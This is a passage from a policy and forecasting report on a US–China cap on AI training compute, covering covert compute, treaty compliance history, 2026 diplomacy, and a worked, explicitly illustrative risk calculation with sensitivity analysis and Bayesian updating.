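| 90% | 21 | 63 | 13 | 39 |

The estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra is roughly 1,000 times a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A permitted run would match that model after about four years to six decades, depending on the row and the starting rate. The share that a cap prevents therefore matters far more than whether the starting rate is three or six.

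The 90% row may be too optimistic for a cap on single runs, because researchers could still run any number of small experiments, with help from existing AI models. The AI Futures Project lists the effect of limiting large experiments as an open question, and adds that if the effect is small, governments may have to limit total compute instead. A cap on the stock of chips would at least stop the number of experiments from growing.

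Governments could also lower the cap each year to offset better methods. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 after about two years, and sixteen H100s could perform a run of that size in ten weeks. Inspectors would need to watch ever smaller clusters, which are the hardest to detect. Sytsma (2026) describes the same pressure in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*. Once somebody has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it becomes cheaper, and more actors find it worth acquiring.

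Better training methods would also make a cap easier to evade, because a covert project would need less compute for the same result. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take about three years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. If methods improved threefold a year, then after 2.1 years the site could get the same result in about four months, if it had the new methods.

### What restrictions on research would add

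MIRI's proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would also prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence or makes verification harder, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm there would be evidence of illegal research.

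That last check is clever because it looks for the use of an idea, which needs chips, rather than for the idea itself. It would not catch a researcher who kept the discovery for a secret project. Research needs less equipment than training, and the Oxford Martin School expects a combination of technical and political barriers to limit verification of some kinds of AI activity. Koopmanschap and Barten do not quantify how much a research ban would slow the fall in required compute, and leave that to future work.

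Legal restrictions would still end most open publication and most corporate research on new methods, even if some people broke the rules. If today's progress depends on thousands of researchers reading one another's papers, a few secret groups would advance more slowly. Any estimate of how much more slowly is a guess, and the number of human researchers would become a less reliable guide as AI research assistants improve.

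### Many sites, long inference and released models

Distributed training spreads one run over several data centers, so power use at a single site would be weaker evidence of a large run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that there are already about 500 data centers with more than 10 MW of capacity, and that more efficient chips will make small pockets of compute still harder to find. A chip register would lose less of its value, because a distributed run needs about the same total number of chips.

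Splitting a training run across sites slows it down, because the sites must exchange results over slow connections. If this halved the speed, a network with 10,000 H100s would need about six years instead of three to reach 10^27 FLOP. Demonstrations so far have used models well below the frontier, so nobody knows how much the largest runs would slow down. Forecasters who rely on satellites to enforce the cap should give this slowdown more weight than those who rely on counting chips.

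Most caps on training runs leave a bigger gap by not counting compute used after training. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it works longer on each answer or if many copies work together. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and three more years at that rate would multiply it by almost 100. A treaty that capped training at 10^24 FLOP but didn't limit the supply of chips would allow all of this growth, while a cap on the stock of chips would prevent most of it.

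Developers can also train a model on the output of a stronger one, which is called distillation. A small training run that the cap permits can therefore produce a model with some of the capabilities of one from an earlier, much larger run. The AI Futures Project lists finding better ways to limit this gain as an open problem.

Existing models limit what a cap can achieve. Scher and colleagues point to two that anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5 × 10^24. Both were close to the best models of their time with only four or five times the compute that MIRI would permit, so a cap at 10^24 FLOP would not take the world back to much weaker AI.

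MIRI's draft would limit further training of such models to 10^23 FLOP, but a cluster small enough to stay unmonitored could reach that figure in about ten weeks. This looks like the hardest of the draft's numerical training limits to enforce. The danger depends on how far the released models can be improved, and anyone enforcing a cap that takes effect in 2028 will have to deal with whatever models companies release before then.

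### Which quantities have a defensible range

The hidden stock of compute at the start of an agreement is the easiest of these quantities to bound. If the United States prepares well, a forecaster could use 0.1 to 1.4% of the world total, based on the AI Futures Project's estimate. For a hasty agreement with poor records, a forecaster could go up to 3%, the central estimate for chips already smuggled into China, or even 7%, the top of Epoch's interval. A forecaster can also estimate how much slower research would be with only a small hidden stock. A tenfold cut in compute slows research by a factor of about 3 to 8, a range that covers both Gan's assumption and the AI Futures Project's interval.

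Under Epoch's assumptions, between 10% and 80% of chip smuggling is detected. That range is too wide to narrow a forecast much, and the detection rate for a covert government project could fall outside it. The delay before detection has no empirical range, so forecasters would do better to calculate the risk for several cases, such as detection after six months, after two years and never, than to pick one number and attach an interval to it.

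Without a cap, it is reasonable to start by assuming that algorithmic progress is threefold a year, and then to test how the result changes at sixfold. There is no comparable basis for estimating the rate under a cap, with or without a ban on research, or how much capability people could add to released models by running them longer. These quantities determine whether a cap of 10^24 FLOP leads to a delay of a few years or several decades, so a forecast should show its result for more than one value of each.

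## Whether an agreement would be reached and kept

The previous estimates of hidden chips and detection rates assume that two governments have signed an agreement and might break it. In the sample question about a US–China cap, P(A) is the chance that they sign, and the chance that they comply is factored into P(C | A).

### Five earlier agreements

No treaty has ever limited compute, so the nearest evidence comes from treaties on weapons and dangerous chemicals.

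| Agreement | What it limited | How parties checked | Known cheating | Time until discovery | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers, size of each cruiser | Exchange of figures, naval attachés | Japan and Italy built oversized cruisers | About 5 years for one Italian ship | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936 |
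| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | All biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret program | Suspicion after 4 years, a defector's testimony after 14 | Still in force |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, and on-site inspections until 2001 | Russia tested a banned cruise missile, according to the United States | About 6 years from first test to formal accusation | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
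| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Nuclear weapons in all but five member states | Inspections of declared nuclear material | Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran, among others | About 10 years for Iraq, nearly 20 for Iran | Still in force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | National reports, measurements of the atmosphere | Factories in eastern China made the banned gas CFC-11 | 5 to 6 years | Still in force |

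Somebody cheated on each of these five agreements. They are famous cases, not a random sample, but a forecast that assumes full compliance with a compute cap would be hard to defend.

The damage from these violations varied widely. The oversized cruisers hardly changed the balance between the navies, and CFC-11 emissions fell again soon after scientists exposed them. But the Soviet biological program employed tens of thousands of people, and the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969. That is close to the worst outcome in Gan's agreement game, which is that one country pauses while the other secretly continues.

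Discovery was slow. In Gan's main example, monitors deter cheating if they find it after an average of 31 months, a rate of 0.032 times a month. With a response window of 12 months, that means catching a cheater in time in 32% of cases. The share falls to 18% if the average wait is five years, and to 10% if it is ten. These waits probably overstate the problem somewhat, because intelligence agencies often suspect a violation before their governments announce it, and because cheating that monitors deter never enters the record. But the record also omits violations that nobody ever found.

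A violation can remain in dispute for years after it is discovered. American satellites found a forbidden Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, but the Soviet government didn't admit the violation until 1989. A six-year dispute over a suspicious data center would last longer than any response window in Gan's examples.

The record is better where inspectors had real access. The INF Treaty had the most intrusive checks of the five, and the violation that led to its collapse began about seven years after inspections ended. Inspectors entered North Korea's declared nuclear sites in 1992 and found within months that the country's account of its plutonium was false. But North Korea had delayed those inspections for years, and it still tested a bomb in 2006. A compute cap with resident inspectors and a chip register would resemble the INF Treaty more than the Biological Weapons Convention, so forecasters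 have some reason to expect violations to be discovered faster than the table suggests, at least at declared sites.

Parties to an agreement can also compete in whatever it leaves uncapped, without cheating. The naval treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships but not the number of cruisers, and the navies began competing in cruisers. Under a cap on training runs, companies could similarly put their growing stock of chips into inference and small experiments.

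Both of the agreements that collapsed ended after a member gave formal notice of withdrawal. The naval treaty required two years' notice and the INF Treaty six months, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. An open withdrawal is less dangerous than a covert project because the other side can restart its own work at once, but a forecast that runs to 2040 has to include the possibility of withdrawal. Japan left the naval treaty because it no longer accepted the ratio of ships assigned to it, and a country held to a smaller stock of chips might come to reject its limit too.

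### Compliance rates and the treaties nobody signed

Arms control has no agreed overall compliance rate, because nobody can count the violations that stayed secret. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has formally found six countries in breach of their inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That gives a crude violation rate of about 3% among the roughly 185 members that promised not to build nuclear weapons. Most of those members never wanted a bomb, so the rate among governments that were seriously tempted must be far higher. That higher rate is more relevant to a compute cap, because advanced AI would seriously tempt both the United States and China.

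Treaties can also have high compliance but little effect. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed 224 studies and found consistent success only for treaties on trade and finance. In the other fields, including security, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that seemed able to improve results. One reason, given in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), is that governments mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway, which makes compliance easy.

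Signed treaties are a biased sample of attempted agreements because they exclude the negotiations that failed. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and the World Disarmament Conference of the 1930s ended without a treaty, so neither has a compliance record.

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the error this can cause. Of 100 possible arms agreements, 20 are easy to monitor and 80 are hard. Governments would keep 90% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones if they signed them, but they sign only 15 easy ones and five hard ones. A historian who looks only at the signed agreements finds that governments kept about 78% of them. If governments had signed all 100, they would have kept 50%. If a compute cap is hard to monitor, the right figure for it is 40%.

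Some of this selection belongs in a forecast. Two governments that sign a cap will presumably have convinced themselves that they can monitor it, and P(C | A) should reflect that. The record of signed agreements is a much worse guide if the forecaster imagines a binding cap on governments that never wanted one, as a survey question about causal effects might require.

### When monitoring is itself a threat

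The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that rivals rarely make deals to avoid the cost of an arms race because such deals need monitoring. Monitoring assures each side that the other is complying, but it can also show a rival where to strike or how weak the defenses are. A deal is possible only if some level of transparency is high enough to give assurance and low enough to be safe. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, the arms races between the world wars, and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries.

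The Cold War also shows how the trade-off can ease. In 1955, the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal that each country let the other photograph it from the air. Both countries later took such photographs by satellite, without needing permission, and in 1972 they agreed to limit missile silos and submarine launch tubes, which they could count in the photographs. The agreement didn't limit the number of warheads, which they couldn't count this way, and both countries put more warheads on each missile.

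Gan's game can include the argument. The countries in it accept at most 0.056 findings per month, and deterrence needs at least 0.032. If the danger of exposure increased the burden of each unit of monitoring on a country by about three-quarters, the most it would accept would fall to 0.032. If the burden increased any further, no agreement could hold, even on the first day.

How much harm exposure would do depends on what inspectors need to see. To enforce a cap on the stock of chips, they need to count the chips and know where they are. A list of sites could help an attacker choose targets, but satellites can already find most large data centers, so declaring them reveals little. The trade-off between verification and security is therefore mild for this kind of cap, much as it was for missile silos.

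A cap on training runs is harder because inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing, which brings them close to the model weights and unpublished methods that a rival would most like to steal. American officials already suspect theft. Before the September talks with China, an unnamed source told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that Washington wanted to bring up Chinese companies' alleged distillation of American models. Hardware that could verify compliance without revealing the model would ease the problem, which is one reason its slow development matters for a forecast.

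Coe and Vaynman's argument seems strongest for military and intelligence data centers. Inspecting them would expose secret operations, and exempting them would leave room for a covert project. Inspections would also reveal how far behind a country is, and that country may consider this as dangerous as losing a secret. Both governments might accept an agreement that requires chip counts at every site but inspections inside only the civilian ones. This would give less assurance than a fully inspected cap, so a forecaster should not assume the same detection rate.

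### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*.

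By May 2026, the United States and China had gone about two years without an official dialogue on AI, as Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that month to resume the dialogue.

The second U.S.-China summit of the year was held in Washington from September 23 to 25. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two on AI: a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House announced the same two things but called the first a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither the Xinhua list nor the White House announcement mentions a limit on training, chips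 or capabilities.

The summit came in a month when the heads of leading American AI companies asked for slower AI development. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic while warning that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also scaled back development and said that competitive pressure could not justify recklessness. But within a week of the summit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

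In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined Washington's aims for the dialogue. He expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These measures are useful, and shared testing methods could one day help inspectors, but they don't restrain either country.

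Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but made no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The same day, Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit there that the United States opposed robust regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*.

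A day later, Trump seemed to change direction. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" because the technology might be "too super". He didn't say what the guardrails would restrict or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent gave the only specific example. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he reports an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and says that it doesn't affect the competition for AI supremacy. No written statement from the talks contains that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Officials expected the two presidents to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

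By late November 2026, the US and Chinese governments had a dialogue, an incident channel and an oral promise of guardrails. Bharath Reddy, a researcher at India's Takshashila Institution, had predicted roughly this in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, published in The Indian Express. He thinks that incident reporting, common safety tests and controls on who may use the most dangerous models are feasible, but that limits on capability are not, because neither companies nor countries believe they can risk slowing down alone. An incident channel might reduce the risk that one country mistakes an AI accident for an attack, but it would not make training runs smaller, so forecasters should not count it as a weak compute cap.

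On November 16, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries' data centers. If the rules work, China's AI companies will have less compute, which in Gan's game makes a later agreement easier to keep. But the rules may also make an agreement harder to reach, because China threatened countermeasures within days.

### Forecasts that restraint will happen

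The newest panel forecast concerns national restrictions. In its ninth LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. Respondents who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected a late one thought voluntary restraint would replace government action.

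On June 12, 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This nearly settled the question, but it didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

The 50% forecast is a poor substitute for the probability of a compute cap. The question could resolve yes if one government held back one model for a few months, with no limit on training and no involvement from China. Forecasts of an actual agreement are much lower. Metaculus forecasters, before the 2026 summits, put the chance of any US–China treaty on AI regulation by 2030 at 20%. *AI 2040* gives the verified deal it describes a 3% to 15% chance.

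A 2023 forecast gave about a 40% chance that the United States and China would negotiate seriously over an agreement to prohibit risky training runs, with inspections and checks built into chips. "Serious" meant that the talks would eventually succeed unless a catastrophe or a loss of control over events came first. The estimate combined a 60% chance that the United States and its allies would first agree on what they wanted with a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow.

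The 40% estimate assumed that policymakers and the public in both countries were so alarmed about extreme risks that drastic measures had become possible, and that at least ten experienced people were working mainly on bringing about the agreement. Quoting the estimate without these conditions makes it seem much more optimistic than it was. If the chance of meeting both conditions were 30%, cases in which they were met would add only 12 percentage points to the overall probability.

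Whether the first condition now holds is debatable. A follow-up forecast, also from 2023, gave a 60% chance that American policymakers would reach that level of alarm by 2026 if they hadn't already. In November 2026, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA. The president, who would have to sign an agreement, was still promising to block regulation, which suggests that alarm had spread but had not yet reached the president.

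Timing may be a bigger obstacle than willingness. The 2023 forecast was that a signed agreement would take about four years from the start of such alarm, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. Even if the alarm began in autumn 2026, an agreement would be signed around late 2030, or late 2028 at the early end of the interval. Both dates are after January 1, 2028, the deadline for an agreement to be in force in the sample question about a US–China cap.

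Governments have sometimes moved faster. The Washington naval conference lasted twelve weeks, although the first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles took two and a half years. The naval powers needed no new inspection system, but a compute cap at 10^24 FLOP would need a register of nearly all the world's AI chips. Two frightened governments might sign a freeze on the largest training runs within months and add verification later. For the first few years, the agreement would rely on the kind of weak monitoring that allowed most past cheating.

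### What the chance of an agreement changes

A low chance of reaching an agreement doesn't make the agreement less effective, but it matters to people deciding whether to work for one. Their decision depends on how much they can change that chance.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cap would lower the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points. A campaign that raises the chance of a cap by 2 percentage points, whether from 5% to 7% or from 40% to 42%, then lowers the expected risk by 2% of 15 points, or 0.3 points.

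Seeking a treaty can also change the risk even if no treaty follows. If a government put off domestic rules while it waited for a treaty, and the delay added half a percentage point of risk in the 93% of cases where the treaty never came, the first campaign would raise the overall risk, because the delay would add almost 0.5 points and the chance of a treaty would remove only 0.3. Preparations such as a chip register could instead lower the risk, since a government could use them to enforce its own rules even if the talks failed.

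## A worked estimate: how enforcement and cooperation change the result

Two governments that sign a compute cap may keep it, cheat on it in secret or abandon it openly. The risk of catastrophe under the agreement is the risk in each of these cases weighted by its probability, plus any extra risk of war that enforcement creates:

P(C | A) = P(holds) × risk if it holds + P(evaded) × risk if evaded + P(breaks down) × risk after breakdown + added war risk

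Nobody has published these inputs for a compute cap, so the numbers below are invented. They assume that the cap in the sample question is in force by January 1, 2028, and the forecast runs to the end of 2040. The assumed risk of catastrophe without an agreement is 40%.

| What happens to the cap | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds | 70% | 15% | 10.5 points |
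| A party secretly evades it | 15% | 40% | 6.0 points |
| It openly breaks down | 15% | 45% | 6.75 points |
| Total | 100% | | 23.25% |

Leaving war aside for now, the agreement lowers the risk from 40% to 23.3%. The 15% allows for danger from existing models and from better training methods. Secret evasion leaves the risk the same as it would be with no agreement. Breakdown is slightly worse than never signing, because the race restarts with more suspicion and perhaps more chips.

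If the cap has only a 40% chance of holding, and each kind of failure a 30% chance, the risk is 31.5% and the fall is 8.5 points. When the two failures are equally likely, their average risk is 42.5%, and the agreement stops helping when

P(holds) × 15% + (1 − P(holds)) × 42.5% = 40%

which gives a P(holds) of about 9%. The break-even point is this low because failure is barely worse than having no agreement. If breakdown left a 70% risk, as someone persuaded by Forethought's dry-tinder objection might expect, the average risk after a failure would be 55%, and the cap would need a 37.5% chance of holding.

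Over the 13 years of the forecast, a 70% chance that the cap holds corresponds to a failure rate of about 2.7% a year. A 40% chance corresponds to 6.8% a year, and the 9% break-even point corresponds to 17%. A constant rate probably understates the risk of failure in the later years, because better training methods push each enforcement policy toward what Koopmanschap and Barten call its "enforcement breaking point", the compute threshold at which it stops working.

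### Changing one input at a time

van der Gaag and Renooij (2013), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, describe a way to check calculations built on probabilities that experts have supplied. Their example is a network of 932 linked probabilities for judging how far a cancer of the esophagus has advanced. An analyst changes one probability and rescales its alternatives in proportion, so that they still add up to 100%. The analyst then works out the slope, which is how much the result moves per unit of change in the input, and the admissible deviation, which is how far the input can move before the conclusion changes. In the medical case, the conclusion is the most likely stage of the cancer. For a cap, it can be the claim that the agreement lowers the risk.

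The table applies this method to the invented inputs. The ranges are also invented.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Risk with agreement | Effect of a one-point change | Value at which the gain disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the cap holds | 70% | 40–90% | 31.5–17.8% | 0.28 points | 9% |
| Risk if it holds | 15% | 5–30% | 16.3–33.8% | 0.70 points | 39% |
| Chance of secret evasion | 15% | 5–40% | 21.3–28.2% | 0.20 points | 100% |
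| Chance of open breakdown | 15% | 5–40% | 20.7–29.6% | 0.26 points | 80% |
| Risk if evaded | 40% | 25–60% | 21.0–26.3% | 0.15 points | None |
| Risk after breakdown | 45% | 30–70% | 21.0–27.0% | 0.15 points | None |

The total depends most on the risk if the cap holds, whether each risk changes by one percentage point or over its whole range. That risk applies in 70% of cases, while the risk after each kind of failure applies in only 15%. Even if secret evasion made catastrophe certain, the total would be 32.3%, still below 40%.

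The risk if the cap holds is also very uncertain. Scaled to a 40% baseline, Gan's two estimates for a 24-month mutual pause would give a risk of about 3.5% or 32%, depending on whether the first country to finish the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other. Both estimates assume that compute keeps growing during the pause, so they are only a rough guide to a cap, but the gap between them shows that better inspections alone can't resolve the uncertainty. The risk also depends on how productive safety research is while the cap lasts.

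Laskey (2013) introduced this use of slopes in *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks*. A slope is generally reliable only for small changes, so Laskey suggests using slopes to find the important inputs and then trying a reasonable range of values for each. In the cap calculation, the risk changes linearly when only one input changes, so the slopes in the table hold for large changes too.

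Raising one probability means lowering the others, and the rule for lowering them can change the result. Suppose the chance of secret evasion rises from 15% to 30%. If the other two probabilities shrink in proportion, the risk rises from 23.3% to 26.2%. If only the chance that the cap holds shrinks, the risk rises to 27.0%. If only the chance of open breakdown shrinks, the risk falls to 22.5%. *A geometric characterisation of sensitivity analysis in monomial models* (2019) has an example in which two rescaling rules let a probability reach a required level and a third makes that level unreachable. A forecaster who raises the chance of evasion should therefore specify how much less likely each of the other outcomes becomes.

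The fall to 22.5% also reveals an oddity in the inputs, which put the risk of catastrophe 5 points lower when cheating stays secret than when it is discovered and ends the agreement. Laskey warns that probabilities people assess one by one can have consequences they find unintuitive, and recommends revising the model until the expert is satisfied. A forecaster might keep the 40% and 45%, since inspections also deter cheating. Or they might assign a lower risk to breakdowns that follow early discovery, because the honest country still has time to respond if monitors find the cheating within months.

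### Changing two inputs together

The estimate multiplies the chance that the cap holds by the risk if it holds, so changing only one at a time misses part of their combined effect. The table shows how many percentage points the risk falls from the 40% baseline, assuming the two kinds of failure are equally likely.

| Chance that the cap holds | 5% risk if it holds | 15% risk if it holds | 30% risk if it holds |
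|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.3 | 22.3 | 8.8 |
| 70% | 23.8 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 12.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

Strict enforcement adds little if the cap itself doesn't reduce the risk much. Raising the chance that the cap holds from 40% to 90% adds almost 19 percentage points to the benefit if a working cap leaves a 5% risk, but only about 6 if it leaves a 30% risk.

The forecaster's starting estimates determine whether total risk falls more from making the cap one point likelier to hold or from cutting the risk under a working cap by one point. If the risk under a working cap is 15%, making the cap one point likelier to hold lowers the total by 0.275 points. Cutting the risk under a working cap by one point lowers the total by 0.7 points if the cap has a 70% chance of holding, but by only 0.2 points if it has a 20% chance. Cutting that risk therefore has the larger effect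 only when the cap has more than a 27.5% chance of holding. A government deciding where to spend money would also need to compare costs, because a point of one may cost far more than a point of the other.

### War and the starting level of risk

Including war requires a broader definition of catastrophe than the sample question uses. The sum should include only the war risk beyond what a race would bring, and only in cases where AI would not have caused a catastrophe anyway.

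Suppose that this adds 1 percentage point when the cap holds, because of false alarms and threats, and 5 points when it fails. With the original 70% chance of holding, the added risk is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 points, and the agreement still lowers total risk by 14.6 points. But the break-even chance of holding rises from 9% to 24%, because an unreliable cap prevents fewer AI catastrophes and also leads to more confrontations.

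Added war risk offsets more of the benefit when the baseline risk of AI catastrophe is low. In the earlier calculation from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel medians, the risk of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 fell from 6% to 3.6%, so an added 2.4 points of war risk would cancel the gain. In the main example here, the same 2.4 points would cancel only a seventh of the gain.

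If the baseline falls from 40% to 6%, the other AI risks have to fall too, or a cap that held would carry a 15% risk, more than the world without it. A simple method is to shrink all the AI risks in proportion, which gives a risk of 2.25% if the cap holds, 6% if a party evades it and 6.75% if it breaks down. Without the added war risk, the agreement lowers the risk by 2.5 points, the same 42% cut as before, and the break-even chance of holding is still 9%. With the war risk, the gain shrinks to 0.3 points and the break-even chance rises to 66%.

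So a forecaster with a 40% baseline can favor a fairly unreliable cap, while one with a 6% baseline needs to be confident that the cap will hold, even if they agree about everything else. The proportional rule is an assumption. In Gan's hazard equations, the same safety research reduces risk by a larger proportion when the baseline is low, which would slightly lower the confidence the second forecaster needs.

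### Inputs that depend on the same governments

The calculation so far treats the inputs as independent, but governments able to verify a cap may also manage AI better in general. The next table divides the possible pairs of governments into two equally likely groups. It combines evasion and breakdown into one kind of failure and leaves out war. The averages of its first four rows match the main example.

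| | Capable governments | Weak governments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without agreement | 25% | 55% | 40% |
| Chance that the cap holds | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Risk if it holds | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Risk if it fails | 27.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| Risk with agreement | 7.3% | 41.3% | 24.3% |
| Fall in points | 17.8 | 13.8 | 15.8 |

The average fall is one point smaller than in the main example, because most failures now happen to the weak governments, for which failure is most dangerous. This correction is much smaller than the error caused by the selection effect that also distorts conditional markets.

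If capable governments make up 80% of the pairs that sign, the risk given an agreement is 0.8 × 7.25% + 0.2 × 41.25%, or about 14%. The governments that sign would have faced a 31% risk without the treaty, so it lowers their risk by 17 points. The 26-point gap from the overall baseline overstates the treaty's effect because these governments faced a lower risk to begin with.

The terms of an agreement can also make one input depend on another. When both countries in Gan's model do the same safety research and verify it, the remaining risk falls by 22% for a 12-month pause and 39% for a 24-month pause. In Gan's agreement game, each percentage-point reduction in the risk under cooperation also keeps cooperation possible for about two months longer. In the game's main example, this benefit lasts only if checking the research raises monitoring costs by less than 27%.

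In the three-branch calculation, suppose that such a clause lowers the risk if the cap holds from 15% to 10% and raises the chance that it holds from 70% to 80%. The total risk then falls from 23.3% to 16.5%, a reduction of 6.75 points. This is more than the 6.25 points found by adding the separate effects, which are 3.5 points from lowering the risk alone and 2.75 points from raising the chance alone.

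### Reporting a range

A single figure such as 23.3% greatly overstates what anyone knows. The simplest honest report gives a central case, a range, and the inputs behind both, as in this example: "With a 40% baseline, the agreement lowers the risk by about 17 percentage points in the central case. The reduction is between 3 and 31 points if the cap has a 40–90% chance of holding and the risk is 5–30% when it holds."

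The ends of that range combine two unfavorable or two favorable inputs. If the inputs were independent, such combinations would be unlikely, and a forecaster could reasonably report a narrower range. But competence probably affects both inputs, so the extremes deserve more weight. Separate results for high and low baselines would also help, because a range from the panel medians to the estimates in *AI 2040* would mostly reflect disagreement about AI rather than the effects of treaties.

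Agreement among forecasters is a poor reason to narrow the range. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasting communities and AI labs share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. They recommend using forecasts to plan for several scenarios rather than optimizing for one number. For a cap, this would mean preparing for evasion and breakdown even if the central case has a 70% chance of holding.

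### Updating on early signs

Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict how well their draft treaty's verification and enforcement would work. Once inspections begin, though, forecasters will have evidence. Suppose that during the first year, inspectors compare the number of chips in declared data centers with manufacturers' sales records. The counts might fail to match because someone has hidden chips, or because an honest company has kept bad records. With invented chances of a mismatch in each case, Bayes' rule gives the following:

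| What happens to the cap | Starting probability | Chance of a mismatch | Probability after a mismatch | Probability after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It holds | 70% | 10% | 37% | 78% |
| A party secretly evades it | 15% | 50% | 39% | 9% |
| It openly breaks down | 15% | 30% | 24% | 13% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 23.3% | | 32.0% | 21.2% |

A mismatch raises the forecast by almost 9 points, while a match lowers it by only 2. A mismatch should change the forecast more because it has only a 19% chance of happening. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new forecasts average 23.3%, the same as the original forecast. If a forecaster's planned updates don't average out this way, the forecaster should revise either the updates or the starting forecast.

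The result depends heavily on how often honest records fail to match. If the rate is 2% instead of 10%, a mismatch raises the risk to 39% rather than 32%. Slopes are less reliable here because the calculation divides one changing quantity by another, so the risk follows a curve that is steepest at low rates. van der Gaag and Renooij found the same pattern in the cancer network, where one input had a slope of 0.53 at its assessed value of 7% but would have had one of 4.74 at 2%. Inspectors should therefore measure the rate of ordinary record-keeping errors before much depends on it. Scher and colleagues' staged approach would give them time to do so, since it begins with confidence-building and transparency measures and imposes the full restrictions only later.

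A refused inspection is another early sign. Suppose a country refuses an inspection in 5% of the cases in which the cap holds and in 40% of the cases in which it fails. A refusal after a mismatch then raises the risk to about 40%, as high as if nobody had signed. This estimate assumes that the refusal and the mismatch are independent. If the counts failed to match because the country had kept inspectors out of a building, the two are one piece of evidence, and counting it twice would overstate the risk.

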